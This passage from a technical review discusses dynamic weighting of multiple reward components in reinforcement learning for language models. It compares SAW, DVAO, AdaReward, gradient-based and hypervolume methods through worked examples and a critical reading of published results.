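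Taken literally, the formula reduces the picture weight to zero at step 700, so for the last 70% of the run neither the format reward nor the answer given with the picture in view affects the update. A designer who wanted to keep both could stop the ramp at a weight of, say, one half.

Chen and colleagues trained with a single random seed. They found that GDPO scored two points higher than GRPO on average, but they did not compare the ramp with constant weights, so the schedule is plausible but untested. It also depends on a guess about timing. If a model took 1,000 steps to learn to write a valid graph, the length penalty would reach full strength before then.

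### Weights that follow spread

Weights can be set from the rewards observed during training instead of guessed. One argument is that the policy can learn more from a component whose scores still differ between responses than from one on which nearly all responses score the same, and that the small differences remaining on a component the policy has mastered may be scoring error.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four responses to illustrate the problem. Suppose a mastered component gives scores of 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97, where the differences are noise. A component that the policy is just starting to learn gives 0.04 to the first response and 0 to the rest. GRPO on the sums gives advantages of 0, 1.63, −0.82 and −0.82, so it rewards the second response for a lucky score and gives no credit for the first response's real progress. Standardizing each component separately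 before summing still gives the second response a higher advantage than the first, 0.84 against 0.32.

Their remedy, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting or SAW, measures each component's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A component's weight is its share of the total:

weight of component k = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ)

In the example the coefficients are 0.02 and 1.73, so the new component gets 99% of the weight and the first response ranks highest.

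SAW computes the coefficients over the whole batch, which held 2,048 responses in the tool-calling experiments. It can apply the weights to the raw scores before GRPO or to the standardized scores in GDPO. It recalculates the weights at every step, without smoothing or upper and lower bounds, and makes them equal if all the coefficients are close to zero. A designer can also multiply the weights by fixed priorities. These calculations added less than 3% to the time per step.

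The coefficient of variation depends on the mean as well as the spread. For a 0-or-1 score that a fraction p of responses earn, it equals √((1−p)/p), which is 4.36 at 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%, although the standard deviation is the same at 5% and 95%. SAW therefore gives more weight to components that responses rarely satisfy, except those that no response satisfies. The coefficient is about 45 if one of 2,048 responses succeeds and zero if none does.

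Adding a constant to a score also changes its weight. Tool-calling correctness ranges from −3 to 3, and SAW adds 3 because it requires positive means. A model that averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1 then has a coefficient of variation of 0.2 instead of 0.5. He and colleagues acknowledge this compression. In the GRPO version, multiplying a score by ten leaves its SAW weight unchanged, so its influence on the sum grows tenfold.

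*DVAO* uses the standard deviation itself, measured separately in each group, and applies the weights to standardized scores:

weight of component k = wₖsₖ / (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

Here wₖ is the designer's own weight and sₖ is the component's standard deviation in the group. There is again no smoothing. The formula looks like a large departure from GRPO, but most of it cancels. Multiplying a standardized score by sₖ undoes its division by sₖ. What remains is

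advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − group mean of R) / (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

where R is the ordinary weighted sum of raw rewards. DVAO thus ranks the responses in a group exactly as GRPO does, and only the divisor differs. In the group of four from the opening section, it gives the correct answer and both short wrong answers 0.23 each, so the tie that decoupled normalization had broken returns. A style score from 0 to 100 would dominate again too. The experiments in *DVAO* avoid this by keeping every reward between 0 and 1.

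DVAO changes how much each group affects the policy update. Its divisor is never smaller than GRPO's. With two equally variable reward components, the advantages shrink to 71% of GRPO's if the components are uncorrelated and to 50% if their correlation is −0.5. Groups in which the components oppose each other therefore change the policy less.

DVAO also removes the distortion that standardizing causes when a component barely varies. In the earlier example with one correct answer and a style difference of 0.01, decoupled normalization gave the correct answer and the slightly more stylish wrong answer 1.0 each. DVAO gives them 1.48 and −0.48.

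### Weights that follow the distance to a target

Another approach is to adjust the weights according to how much each component can still improve. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to decide which of two answers is better by writing a discussion between several imagined evaluators. Four reward components score the verdict, the quality of the debate, whether debating helped, and the format. The format score stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the other three kept improving throughout training.

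Their rule, AdaReward, gives each component a target and updates its weight every five steps:

1. Subtract the component's average reward in the batch from its target. The result is the gap.
2. Multiply the current weight by 1 + 0.5 × gap if the component is below its target, or by 1 + 0.1 × gap if it is at or above it.
3. Clip the result to the component's bounds.
4. Set the new weight to 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the clipped result.

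The targets are 0.95 for the verdict, 0.85 for both debate quality and whether debating helped, and 0.99 for format. The verdict's weight starts at 5 and must stay between 3 and 10. The other weights must stay between 1 and 4. All the weights apply to standardized scores.

Qian and colleagues describe the rule as moving weight away from saturated components, but with their constants it barely lowers the weight on format. A perfect format score exceeds its target by only 0.01, which reduces the weight by 0.07% per update, or about 7% after 500 steps. Format loses influence mainly because other weights rise. If every component stayed below target for long enough, the verdict's weight would double from 5 to 10 and the weights that start at 2 would rise to 4, restoring the original proportions.

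AdaReward's adjustments also accumulate, so a component that stays 0.3 below its target gains about 10% in weight at every update. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule whose adjustments don't accumulate in this way. It keeps a moving average of each component's mean reward, starting from 0.5, and subtracts that average from 1 to get the component's headroom. A softmax then turns the headrooms into weights by dividing each by a constant called the temperature, exponentiating, and rescaling so that the weights add up to one.

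Under this rule, a constant headroom gives a constant weight, but the weight depends strongly on the temperature. Headrooms of 0.9 and 0.1 give weights of 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.2. The rule therefore imposes a minimum weight, then rescales the weights again. It updates the weights at every step.

### Three updates by hand

Suppose a policy answers a prompt ten times at each of three points in training, and each response scores 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. At the first point, no responses are correct and five have the right format. At the second, one is correct and eight have the right format. At the third, five are correct and all ten have the right format. For simplicity, each group of ten is also the batch.

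For a variance-based rule, take DVAO with equal designer weights. The spread is again √(p(1−p)).

| Update | Correct | Format | Spread, correct | Spread, format | Weight, correct | Weight, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 | 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

AdaReward is an example of a gap-based rule. Its published constants set targets of 0.95 for correctness and 0.99 for format, and start both weights at 2 with bounds of 1 and 4.

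| Update | Component | Gap | Proposed weight | New weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.95 | 2 × 1.475 = 2.95 | 0.6 + 2.065 = 2.67 | 53% |
| 1 | Format | 0.49 | 2 × 1.245 = 2.49 | 0.6 + 1.743 = 2.34 | 47% |
| 2 | Correct | 0.85 | 2.665 × 1.425 = 3.80 | 0.800 + 2.658 = 3.46 | 58% |
| 2 | Format | 0.19 | 2.343 × 1.095 = 2.57 | 0.703 + 1.796 = 2.50 | 42% |
| 3 | Correct | 0.45 | 3.458 × 1.225 = 4.24, clipped to 4 | 1.037 + 2.8 = 3.84 | 61% |
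| 3 | Format | −0.01 | 2.499 × 0.999 = 2.50 | 0.750 + 1.747 = 2.50 | 39% |

The two rules differ most at the first update, when no response is correct yet, so the correctness score is as far from its target as possible and does not vary. DVAO gives correctness no weight, while AdaReward gives it the larger share. AdaReward's weighting has no effect until a correct response appears, because all ten standardized correctness scores are zero.

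At the second update, DVAO makes correctness worth exactly as much as format, as GRPO would. AdaReward, using the weights it set at the first update, makes correctness worth 1.5 times as much as format, and SAW would make it worth eight times as much. For SAW, the coefficients of variation are 3 for correctness and 0.5 for format, which give weights of 0.86 and 0.14, and standardization widens the difference further. SAW reacts more strongly to a rare success here than AdaReward's gap rule does, even though SAW, like DVAO, looks like a variance rule.

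The better reaction depends on why the component is stuck. If the policy can solve the problem but rarely finds the solution, it helps to reinforce the first success strongly. If the target is out of reach, the gap never closes and the weight climbs to its upper bound, so the choice of bound determines the weight.

The opposite disagreement occurs when a component reaches its target but still varies. If 85% of responses satisfy a 0-or-1 component whose target is 0.85, the gap is zero and AdaReward leaves the weight alone. The standard deviation is still 0.36, so a variance rule still treats the component as informative. A target lets the designer specify what level is good enough, which the spread alone doesn't indicate. Spread can also come entirely from scoring noise, which affects the gap between the average and the target much less.

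### Smoothing and update intervals

Raising the weight of a reward component changes the policy, which changes the scores used to set the weight. If the policy takes twenty steps to respond and the program raises the weight at every step, the weight rises twenty times before the effect shows. The component's score then overshoots while the scores of other components fall, and the program shifts the weights back.

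A longer interval between weight updates gives the policy time to respond but may miss fast changes. In *JudgePanel*, for example, the format component stopped improving after about 50 steps. An interval of five steps would allow ten updates in that time, and an interval of 50 would allow one.

Smoothing involves the same trade-off. A moving average keeps a fraction β of its old value at each update and takes the rest from the new measurement. With β = 0.3, only 9% of the original value remains after two updates, but independent measurement errors shrink only to 73% of their original size. With β = 0.9, the errors shrink to 23%, but the average takes 22 updates to lose 90% of its original value.

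These figures apply to rules that average their measurements, as *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* does. The moving average in AdaReward works differently, because its proposed weight is itself a multiple of the current weight. Unless clipping intervenes, steps 2 and 4 combine into

new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.7 × 0.5 × gap)

for a component below its target. The smoothing therefore only makes each step smaller, exactly as replacing 0.5 with 0.35 would. Noise has little effect in any case, since an error of 0.05 in the average reward moves the weight by less than 2%.

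The larger concern is that weight increases accumulate. If a component stays 0.3 below its target, its weight doubles in seven updates, or 35 steps. If the component later settles 0.05 above the target, the weight takes about 1,000 steps to halve. This asymmetry dampens oscillation, but it also keeps the weight high long after the component has caught up.

SAW is stable because it averages over a large batch. DVAO works with single groups, and *DVAO* acknowledges that estimates from groups of four or fewer may be noisy. It suggests moving averages as future work. Besides reducing noise, these would also change the advantages, because an averaged standard deviation no longer cancels the group's own. If style normally has a standard deviation of 0.1, the trivial style lead of 0.01 in the earlier example would add 0.25 to the wrong answer's advantage, compared with 0.015 under the original rule.

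There is little evidence on these settings. Qian and colleagues say that the interval balances responsiveness against stability, but they report results only for an interval of five steps and a smoothing constant of 0.3.

### Results against fixed weights

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on tool calling and on summarizing Reddit posts. The table shows percent accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard and summary scores out of 20 from a language model judge.

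| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| Tool calling, 3B | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |
| Summaries, 1.5B | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

SAW improved every score, but the gains on tool calling range from 0.08 to 1.04 points. Averaging four evaluations for each score reduces the noise from testing a trained model, but doesn't show how much the score would change if the model were trained again. He and colleagues conclude that SAW alone closes most of the gap between GRPO and GDPO. This holds for the smaller model, but the larger one has no gap to close because GDPO scored 0.69 points below GRPO. Liu and colleagues had found GDPO 1.7 points ahead for a model of the same size, so differences of this magnitude are hard to attribute to the weighting.

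The training curves support the proposed mechanism more directly. Under plain GRPO, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and format improved only afterwards. With SAW, format rose sharply at that point and reached its plateau sooner. However, format may have started late because of the rewards' scales, since correctness spans six points and format only one. On summaries, neither component saturated. Under GRPO, SAW raised quality from 8.71 to 9.15 and conciseness from 9.49 to 9.65, as scored by the same judge that supplied the training reward.

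The tests in *DVAO* cover mathematics with a length limit and tool calling with a format requirement. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by compliance with the limit or format, both in percent.

| Model and task | Summed rewards | Decoupled, no batch step | GDPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 39.0 / 96.4 | 38.8 / 96.2 | 13.4 / 97.8 | 42.2 / 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 46.3 / 98.7 | 45.4 / 98.8 | 14.7 / 100.0 | 47.5 / 99.9 |
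| Qwen2.5-3B, tool calling | 51.0 / 60.5 | 53.5 / 64.7 | 52.7 / 65.9 | 56.7 / 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool calling | 58.4 / 76.4 | 44.3 / 68.0 | 60.1 / 68.1 | 63.0 / 79.2 |

The GDPO figures for mathematics are suspicious. They are far below the untrained models' 25.8% and 33.3%, and GDPO adds only a batch step to the method in the neighbouring column, which scored about three times as high. Training on the summed rewards is a better baseline, and DVAO beat it by 1.2 to 5.6 points of accuracy while also improving compliance. Since DVAO and this baseline rank the responses in a group identically, the gain must come from how much weight each group gets, or from chance. *DVAO* averages 16 sampled answers per mathematics problem but reports no repeated training runs.

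Equal weights may be a poor choice for the fixed-weight methods, so *DVAO* also varies the designer's accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9 in five steps, using Qwen3-4B on mathematics and Qwen2.5-3B on tool calling. DVAO offered better trade-offs than the fixed-weight methods on both. Adding the length reward still lowered accuracy. When trained on accuracy alone, the 8B model reached 52.6%, five points more than with DVAO, but only 63.5% of its answers stayed within the length limit.

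*JudgePanel* has the most direct ablation. Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with fixed and adaptive weights under both normalization methods and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks for judging answers. After imitation training but before reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.53% on RewardBench and 83.77% on RM-Bench.

| Benchmark and weights | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, fixed | 87.45 | 89.74 |
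| RewardBench, adaptive | 89.98 | 91.33 |
| RM-Bench, fixed | 83.98 | 84.98 |
| RM-Bench, adaptive | 85.64 | 87.54 |

Adaptive weights scored between 1.6 and 2.6 points higher than fixed weights in all four comparisons. Under GDPO, they account for most of the improvement that reinforcement learning made over the imitation stage. The benchmarks contain about 3,000 and 4,000 items, so sampling error in each score is around half a point, smaller than the gains. The paper reports no repeated training runs. It also reports only one fixed-weight setting, so better fixed weights might have done as well. The text gives the loss from fixing the weights under GDPO as 1.73 and 2.30 points, but the scores in the table imply 1.59 and 2.56.

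Wang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, ran SAW and DVAO in the same codebase on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, with rewards for correctness and length. SAW had the higher correctness reward (0.510 against 0.452), while DVAO had the higher length reward (0.996 against 0.927). The difference fits the formulas, because SAW moves weight towards whichever component responses satisfy less often, while DVAO leaves the trade-off between raw rewards unchanged. GRPO scored 0.296 for correctness and 0.973 for length, but its set-up added a format reward, so its scores are less directly comparable.

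### Choosing rewards with a bandit

Spread and distance to a target are indirect signs that a component deserves more weight. The earlier *DORB* (2020) measures the benefit on held-out data. It treats each reward as one arm of a multi-armed bandit, the problem of finding the most profitable slot machine by playing several. It picks one reward, trains the policy on it for a round, and measures the policy's validation performance. The Exp3 algorithm then makes rewards that led to good results more likely to be picked again, while still trying the others occasionally.

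*Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (2024) uses bandits to adjust the weights of a combined reward instead of switching between rewards. The task is to write counselor replies that reflect back what a client has said. One version, C-DynaOpt, also gives the bandit the current weights and each component's average score on held-out data, so its choice can depend on the state of training.

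Validation performance can show that a component with a large spread does not help the policy learn anything useful, which SAW and DVAO cannot detect. But measuring it requires extra evaluations, and each round gives information about only one choice. The best choice may also change before the bandit has tried them all.

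## Adjusting weights from gradients and from the trade-off front

Gradients show whether an update that raises one reward component will lower another, while averages and spreads of rewards show only how well the policy does on each component. A component's gradient points in the direction of parameter change that raises its average reward fastest, and the gradient's length measures how steep the rise is. When two gradients point in similar directions, one update can improve both components. A training program can also compare checkpoints, the saved versions of the model, to check whether the newest offers a trade-off that no earlier one did.

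In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present two methods for adjusting weights, one based on gradients and the other on the trade-off front. They start from the geometric objection that some trade-offs can't be reached with any set of fixed weights.

### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy improves one component without worsening another. Suppose that only three policies are possible, and that all three are on the front:

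| Policy | Correct | Short | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winded | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Terse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

With a weight of w on correctness and 1 − w on brevity, the long-winded policy totals 0.1 + 0.8w and the terse one 0.9 − 0.8w. At least one of these totals is always 0.5 or more, while the compromise always totals 0.4, so no value of w makes the compromise the best policy. On a graph of the two components, the compromise lies below the straight line between the other two policies, so the front curves inwards, which is called non-convex.

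The picture changes if a policy may act at random. Tossing a coin between the long-winded and the terse policy averages 0.5 on both components, which beats the compromise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) proves the general result that such mixtures fill in the inward curve, so that weighted sums suffice once random policies are allowed. Lu and colleagues cite this survey for the limits of fixed weights, but a language model already samples its responses at random and could in principle learn to mix. (A designer who wants answers that are correct and short at the same time may still dislike the coin toss. In that case the reward should score the two together.)

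The objection may still apply when a network is too small to represent the mixture. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed linear networks that learn several prediction tasks through one shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, a single solution is best for all of them, and any choice of weights leads to it. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and there are generally some balanced optima that no weighted sum can reach. They propose random mixing as the remedy. Their proofs cover linear prediction, so they show that the problem can occur in a trained network, but not that it occurs in language models.

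### Whether moving the weights removes the limit

Changing the weights can bring a policy to the compromise but can't keep it there. As weight shifts from correctness to brevity, a policy that changes gradually may pass through the compromise as it goes from long-winded to terse. If the weights then stop changing, training moves the policy towards whichever extreme now has the higher total reward.

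*Solving Three-Objective Optimization Problems Using Evolutionary Dynamic Weighted Aggregation* (Jin, Okabe and Sendhoff, 2003) makes this distinction for evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection. With moving weights, every point on the front is "dynamically capturable", including points on inward curves, but some points are not stable once the weights are fixed. The trainer therefore has to save checkpoints during the run and pick one afterwards. The search also has to move smoothly between neighbouring points on the front, which Jin and colleagues found it did in many of their problems.

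A different combining rule removes the limit. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) compares several for reinforcement learning and adopts Tchebycheff scalarization, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With an ideal of 0.9 on both components and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.8 for both the long-winded and terse policies and 0.5 for the compromise, so the rule selects the compromise.

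### Rewarding a growing front

Lu and colleagues' first method measures progress by hypervolume. For two components, hypervolume is the area covered by the rectangles that stretch from a reference point to each checkpoint's pair of scores. For more components, it is a volume.

For example, with zero on both components as the reference point, the program might have saved two checkpoints, one scoring 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for brevity, and the other 0.5 and 0.7. Their rectangles have areas of 0.32 and 0.35 and overlap by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the hypervolume is 0.47. A new checkpoint at 0.7 and 0.6 would add a square with sides of 0.2 to the covered area, contributing 0.04 and raising the hypervolume to 0.51. A checkpoint at 0.6 and 0.4 would contribute nothing, because the first checkpoint is at least as good on both components.

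After every update, the program scores the new checkpoint on validation data and turns its contribution into a multiplier:

multiplier = 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(contribution)

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 and is close to its input for small values. A contribution of 0.04 gives a multiplier of 0.56, and no contribution gives 0.5. At the next step, the program computes each response's weighted sum with the designer's weights and multiplies it by the multiplier. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at 0.5 because a multiplier of zero made responses longer and worse, probably because a separate entropy term then dominated the training objective.

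The multiplier is the same for every response and every component, so the method doesn't change the proportions between components. Under REINFORCE, it only changes the size of the update. Under GRPO, it should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. It would have an effect if the reward also contained a term that isn't multiplied, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

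### GradNorm and multiple-gradient descent

The second method uses gradients to change the proportions, and it has two forerunners in multi-task learning, where one network learns several prediction tasks. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, observed that a dominant task produces large gradients, and they adjusted the task weights to bring the gradient lengths into balance. Each task has a target length:

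target length = average length across tasks × (relative remaining loss)^α

A task's remaining loss is its current loss divided by its initial loss, and "relative" means divided by the average of this fraction over all tasks. Suppose two tasks have weighted gradients of lengths 9 and 1, which average 5, and 20% of the first task's loss remains and 60% of the second's. The relative values are 0.5 and 1.5. With α = 1, the target lengths are 2.5 and 7.5, so the slower task gets the longer gradient. With α = 0, both targets are 5. At every update, GradNorm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the gradient lengths closer to their targets, while keeping the sum of the weights constant.

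On NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, GradNorm lowered the error on all three tasks compared with equal weights, for example from 0.944 to 0.925 metres for depth. Fixed weights derived from GradNorm lowered the error further on two of the three. Much of the benefit on this dataset came from finding good weights, which did not need to change during training.

Multiple-gradient descent looks for an update that improves every objective. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, constructs it by taking the shortest weighted average of the gradients, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. This average either improves all the objectives or has length zero, in which case the algorithm stops. The algorithm stops at every point on the Pareto front, but also at some points off it. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task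 Learning* (2021) equivalently describes the chosen update as the update of limited length that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives.

For example, a policy with only two parameters might have a correctness gradient of (2, 0) and a brevity gradient of (−1, 1). An update changes each component by the dot product of the update and that component's gradient, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The equal-weight average of the gradients is (0.5, 0.5), which raises correctness by 1 and leaves brevity unchanged. The shortest weighted average, with weights of 0.4 on correctness and 0.6 on brevity, is (0.2, 0.6), which raises both components by 0.4.

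Multiple-gradient descent can reach points where the trade-off front curves inwards, because it stops wherever no direction improves every component. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports a synthetic test with such a front, in which 100 runs with fixed weights reached only the extremes, while multiple-gradient descent finished near the middle every time. However, the designer cannot control where the algorithm stops, so a component that matters more gets no preference.

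In *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Sener and Koltun (2018) brought the algorithm to deep networks. Their version predicted 40 facial attributes with an average error of 8.25%, against 9.62% for equal weights and 8.44% for GradNorm. Hu, Xian and colleagues cite several later comparisons in which carefully tuned fixed weights matched or beat the specialized methods, although their own experiments found balanced solutions that fixed weights missed. According to *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), sweeping the weights should be enough to explore the whole front, at least for convex problems.

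### Weights from each component's influence

In their second method, Lu and colleagues look for the weights that would most increase the unweighted sum of all the components at the next update. The component gradients are g₁ to gₙ, and the learning rate is η.

1. An update with weights w₁ to wₙ moves the parameters by η(w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ).
2. For small updates, each component changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement.
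3. Adding up these changes gives η(w₁I₁ + … + wₙIₙ), where Iₖ = gₖ · (g₁ + … + gₙ) is the influence of component k.
4. Maximizing this total alone would give all the weight to the component with the largest influence. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old weights, which is their relative entropy multiplied by a constant μ.
5. The best new weights are then the old ones multiplied by an exponential and rescaled to add up to one:

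new weight of component k ∝ old weight of component k × exp(ηIₖ/μ)

A component's influence is the squared length of its own gradient plus its dot products with the other gradients. The rule therefore gives more weight to components that the policy can still improve quickly or whose improvement helps the others, and reduces the weight of components that conflict with the others.

In the two-parameter example, correctness has an influence of 4 − 2 = 2 and brevity has one of 2 − 2 = 0. If the weights start equal and η/μ is 0.1, they become 0.55 for correctness and 0.45 for brevity. The table compares the updates from all the rules.

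| Rule | Weight, correctness | Weight, brevity | Change in correctness | Change in brevity | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Influence | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.30 | −0.20 | 1.10 |

GradNorm and multiple-gradient descent move weight towards brevity, the component with the smaller gradient. The influence rule moves weight towards correctness and makes brevity worse, because it depends only on the total.

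Its larger total also comes from a longer step. The update is 0.79 long, compared with 0.71 for equal weights, and gains slightly less per unit of length (1.39 against 1.41). For a step of fixed length, no weights can raise the plain sum more than equal weights, because the equal-weight update points in the direction that raises that sum fastest. Any lasting benefit must come from the longer steps or from where the changed path leads.

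The rule also depends on the scale of each component's scores. Multiplying one component's scores by ten multiplies the squared length of its gradient by 100 and its dot products with the other gradients by ten, so a designer has to put the components on a common scale first. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every component 0 or 1.

They prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes of the weight updates have a finite sum. The bound is loose. With three equally weighted components, gradients no longer than 1 and step sizes adding up to 1, it allows a ratio of about 400. The same condition makes the weights settle, so late in training the policy again optimizes a nearly fixed weighted sum. The method changes the path of training and determines the final weights, but it doesn't make an inward-curving part of the front stable.

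### Experiments on mathematics and code

Lu and colleagues ran their main tests with Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The three reward components were a correct answer, a response shorter than the average of earlier ones, and clarity, which a program checked by looking for steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". They trained with GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward.

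The baselines for both methods were three sets of fixed weights for accuracy, brevity and clarity: 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 (accuracy-focused), equal weights (balanced), and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 (efficiency-focused). Each result is an average over the checkpoints on that run's Pareto front.

The hypervolume method raised accuracy in seven of nine comparisons with the same fixed weights, and in four of them it improved all three components. Its largest accuracy gain, from 83.2% to 85.0%, came under GRPO, where the multiplier should cancel out, so gains of this size may be due to chance. Even if the test set included all 500 problems, an accuracy of 83% would have a standard error of 1.7 points. REINFORCE runs with identical settings also varied so much that Lu and colleagues repeated them three times and reported the fastest to converge, both for their method and for the baselines.

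The influence method did better against its own baselines. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, response length in tokens and clarity in percent.

| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 83.6 / 831 / 94.8 | 76.4 / 1,375 / 83.0 | 81.5 / 1,100 / 90.5 |
| Balanced | 83.0 / 861 / 96.0 | 76.0 / 1,336 / 85.0 | 82.0 / 847 / 93.7 |
| Efficiency-focused | 83.5 / 842 / 95.0 | 75.5 / 1,361 / 82.5 | 83.0 / 824 / 94.0 |
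| Influence method | 83.6 / 650 / 98.0 | 80.2 / 1,202 / 86.8 | 82.0 / 701 / 98.0 |
| Efficiency-focused, hypervolume settings | 83.7 / 650 / 97.0 | 77.8 / 676 / 98.5 | 83.0 / 565 / 96.7 |

Under GRPO, the influence method matched the best fixed-weight accuracy with responses at least 22% shorter. Under REINFORCE, it performed best on all three components. Under RLOO, its responses were shorter and clearer, but accuracy was a point lower.

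The last row weakens this result. It shows the fixed-weight runs from the hypervolume experiment, which used the same model and dataset but kept the learning rate constant and applied the usual limit on the size of policy updates. For the influence experiments, Lu and colleagues let the learning rate decline and in effect switched that limit off, because their derivation requires the update to be a plain weighted sum of gradients. Under the hypervolume settings, fixed weights matched the influence method with GRPO and produced more accurate, shorter responses with RLOO. With REINFORCE, balanced fixed weights reached 79.8% accuracy in 872 tokens, compared with 80.2% in 1,202 tokens for the influence method. Better training settings therefore helped about as much as dynamic weights did.

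Lu and colleagues also compared their methods with PAMA, which adapts multiple-gradient descent to language models. PAMA reached only 34 to 38% accuracy, with responses close to the 2,048-token maximum. They wrote their own version because the original code was not public, so the result is weak evidence about PAMA's performance.

During training, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of that weight shifted to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. Under GRPO, the influence method reached its trade-off front in 62.6 steps on average, compared with 71.5 for fixed weights. It needed 8.2 fewer steps than fixed weights under RLOO and 1.3 fewer under REINFORCE. Across all three algorithms, it needed an average of 6.1 fewer steps, or about 9%. The hypervolume method needed 2.5 fewer steps than fixed weights under GRPO, but 1.7 more under REINFORCE and 1.4 more under RLOO.

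Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on algebra problems from the MATH dataset and on SafeSQL, in which a model writes database code that must return the right data and resist injection attacks. In other tests, they replaced Qwen with DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They again report better trade-offs than the baseline, with the influence method best overall on SafeSQL. For Mistral and Llama, clarity quickly reached its ceiling, so only the comparison of accuracy against length was informative.

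He and colleagues tested the influence method separately, comparing it with SAW and with equal weights. It beat equal weights in five of six comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.9 points on tool calling and by 0.14 and 0.56 points out of 20 on summaries. In the sixth, which used the 3B model trained with GRPO, it scored 0.7 points lower than equal weights. SAW outscored the influence method in all six, by at most 0.8 points.

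### The cost of separate gradients

Ordinary training computes one gradient for the whole weighted sum. Multiple-gradient descent and the influence method compute one for each component, and each requires its own backward pass through the network, which is often the most computationally intensive part of a training step. In tests by He and colleagues with two components, the influence method made each step take 159 to 189% longer. A 9% reduction in the number of steps would offset only a small part of that added time.

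Lu and colleagues reduced the computation by using only the gradients of layers 10 to 25, reasoning that middle layers hold the most general knowledge. The saving is limited because a backward pass must cross all the later layers to reach the middle ones. Even with this reduction, their influence runs averaged 24 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume runs. The hypervolume method needs no extra gradients but requires a validation test after every update.

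GradNorm needs much less compute because it measures gradients only in the last layer that all tasks share, which added about 5% to training time on NYUv2. Sener and Koltun found a shortcut for networks in which a shared encoder feeds a separate output module for each task. They compute the gradients with respect to the encoder's output instead of its parameters, which takes a single backward pass. Training time fell from 38.6 to 23.3 hours with three tasks and from 429.9 to 16.1 hours with 40, with no loss of accuracy. The shortcut doesn't apply directly to a composite reward, because every component scores the same response and none has its own output module.

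### Models with no free improvement

Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little from either method. When Lu and colleagues trained them under the same settings, shorter responses consistently came with lower accuracy. They suggest that pretraining had already brought these models close to their limits, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn some of the components, and they doubt that further training of this kind can fix either problem.

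Qwen3-8B, by contrast, could shorten its responses with almost no loss of accuracy, so a better path could improve both brevity and accuracy. Once a model is on its trade-off front, new weights can only improve one reward component by making another worse, and the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter responses.

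## Setting targets and limits instead of weights

Designers often find it easier to set a limit, such as an average answer length of at most 2,000 tokens, than to decide how many points of accuracy a saving of 500 tokens is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes one component and requires the averages of the others to stay above or below given thresholds. During training, it adjusts the weights on the constrained components, called Lagrange multipliers, until their averages meet those thresholds.

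### Deriving the update

Let J₀ be the policy's average main reward and J₁ its average safety score, which has to reach a threshold d. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L = J₀ + λ(J₁ − d), with λ ≥ 0

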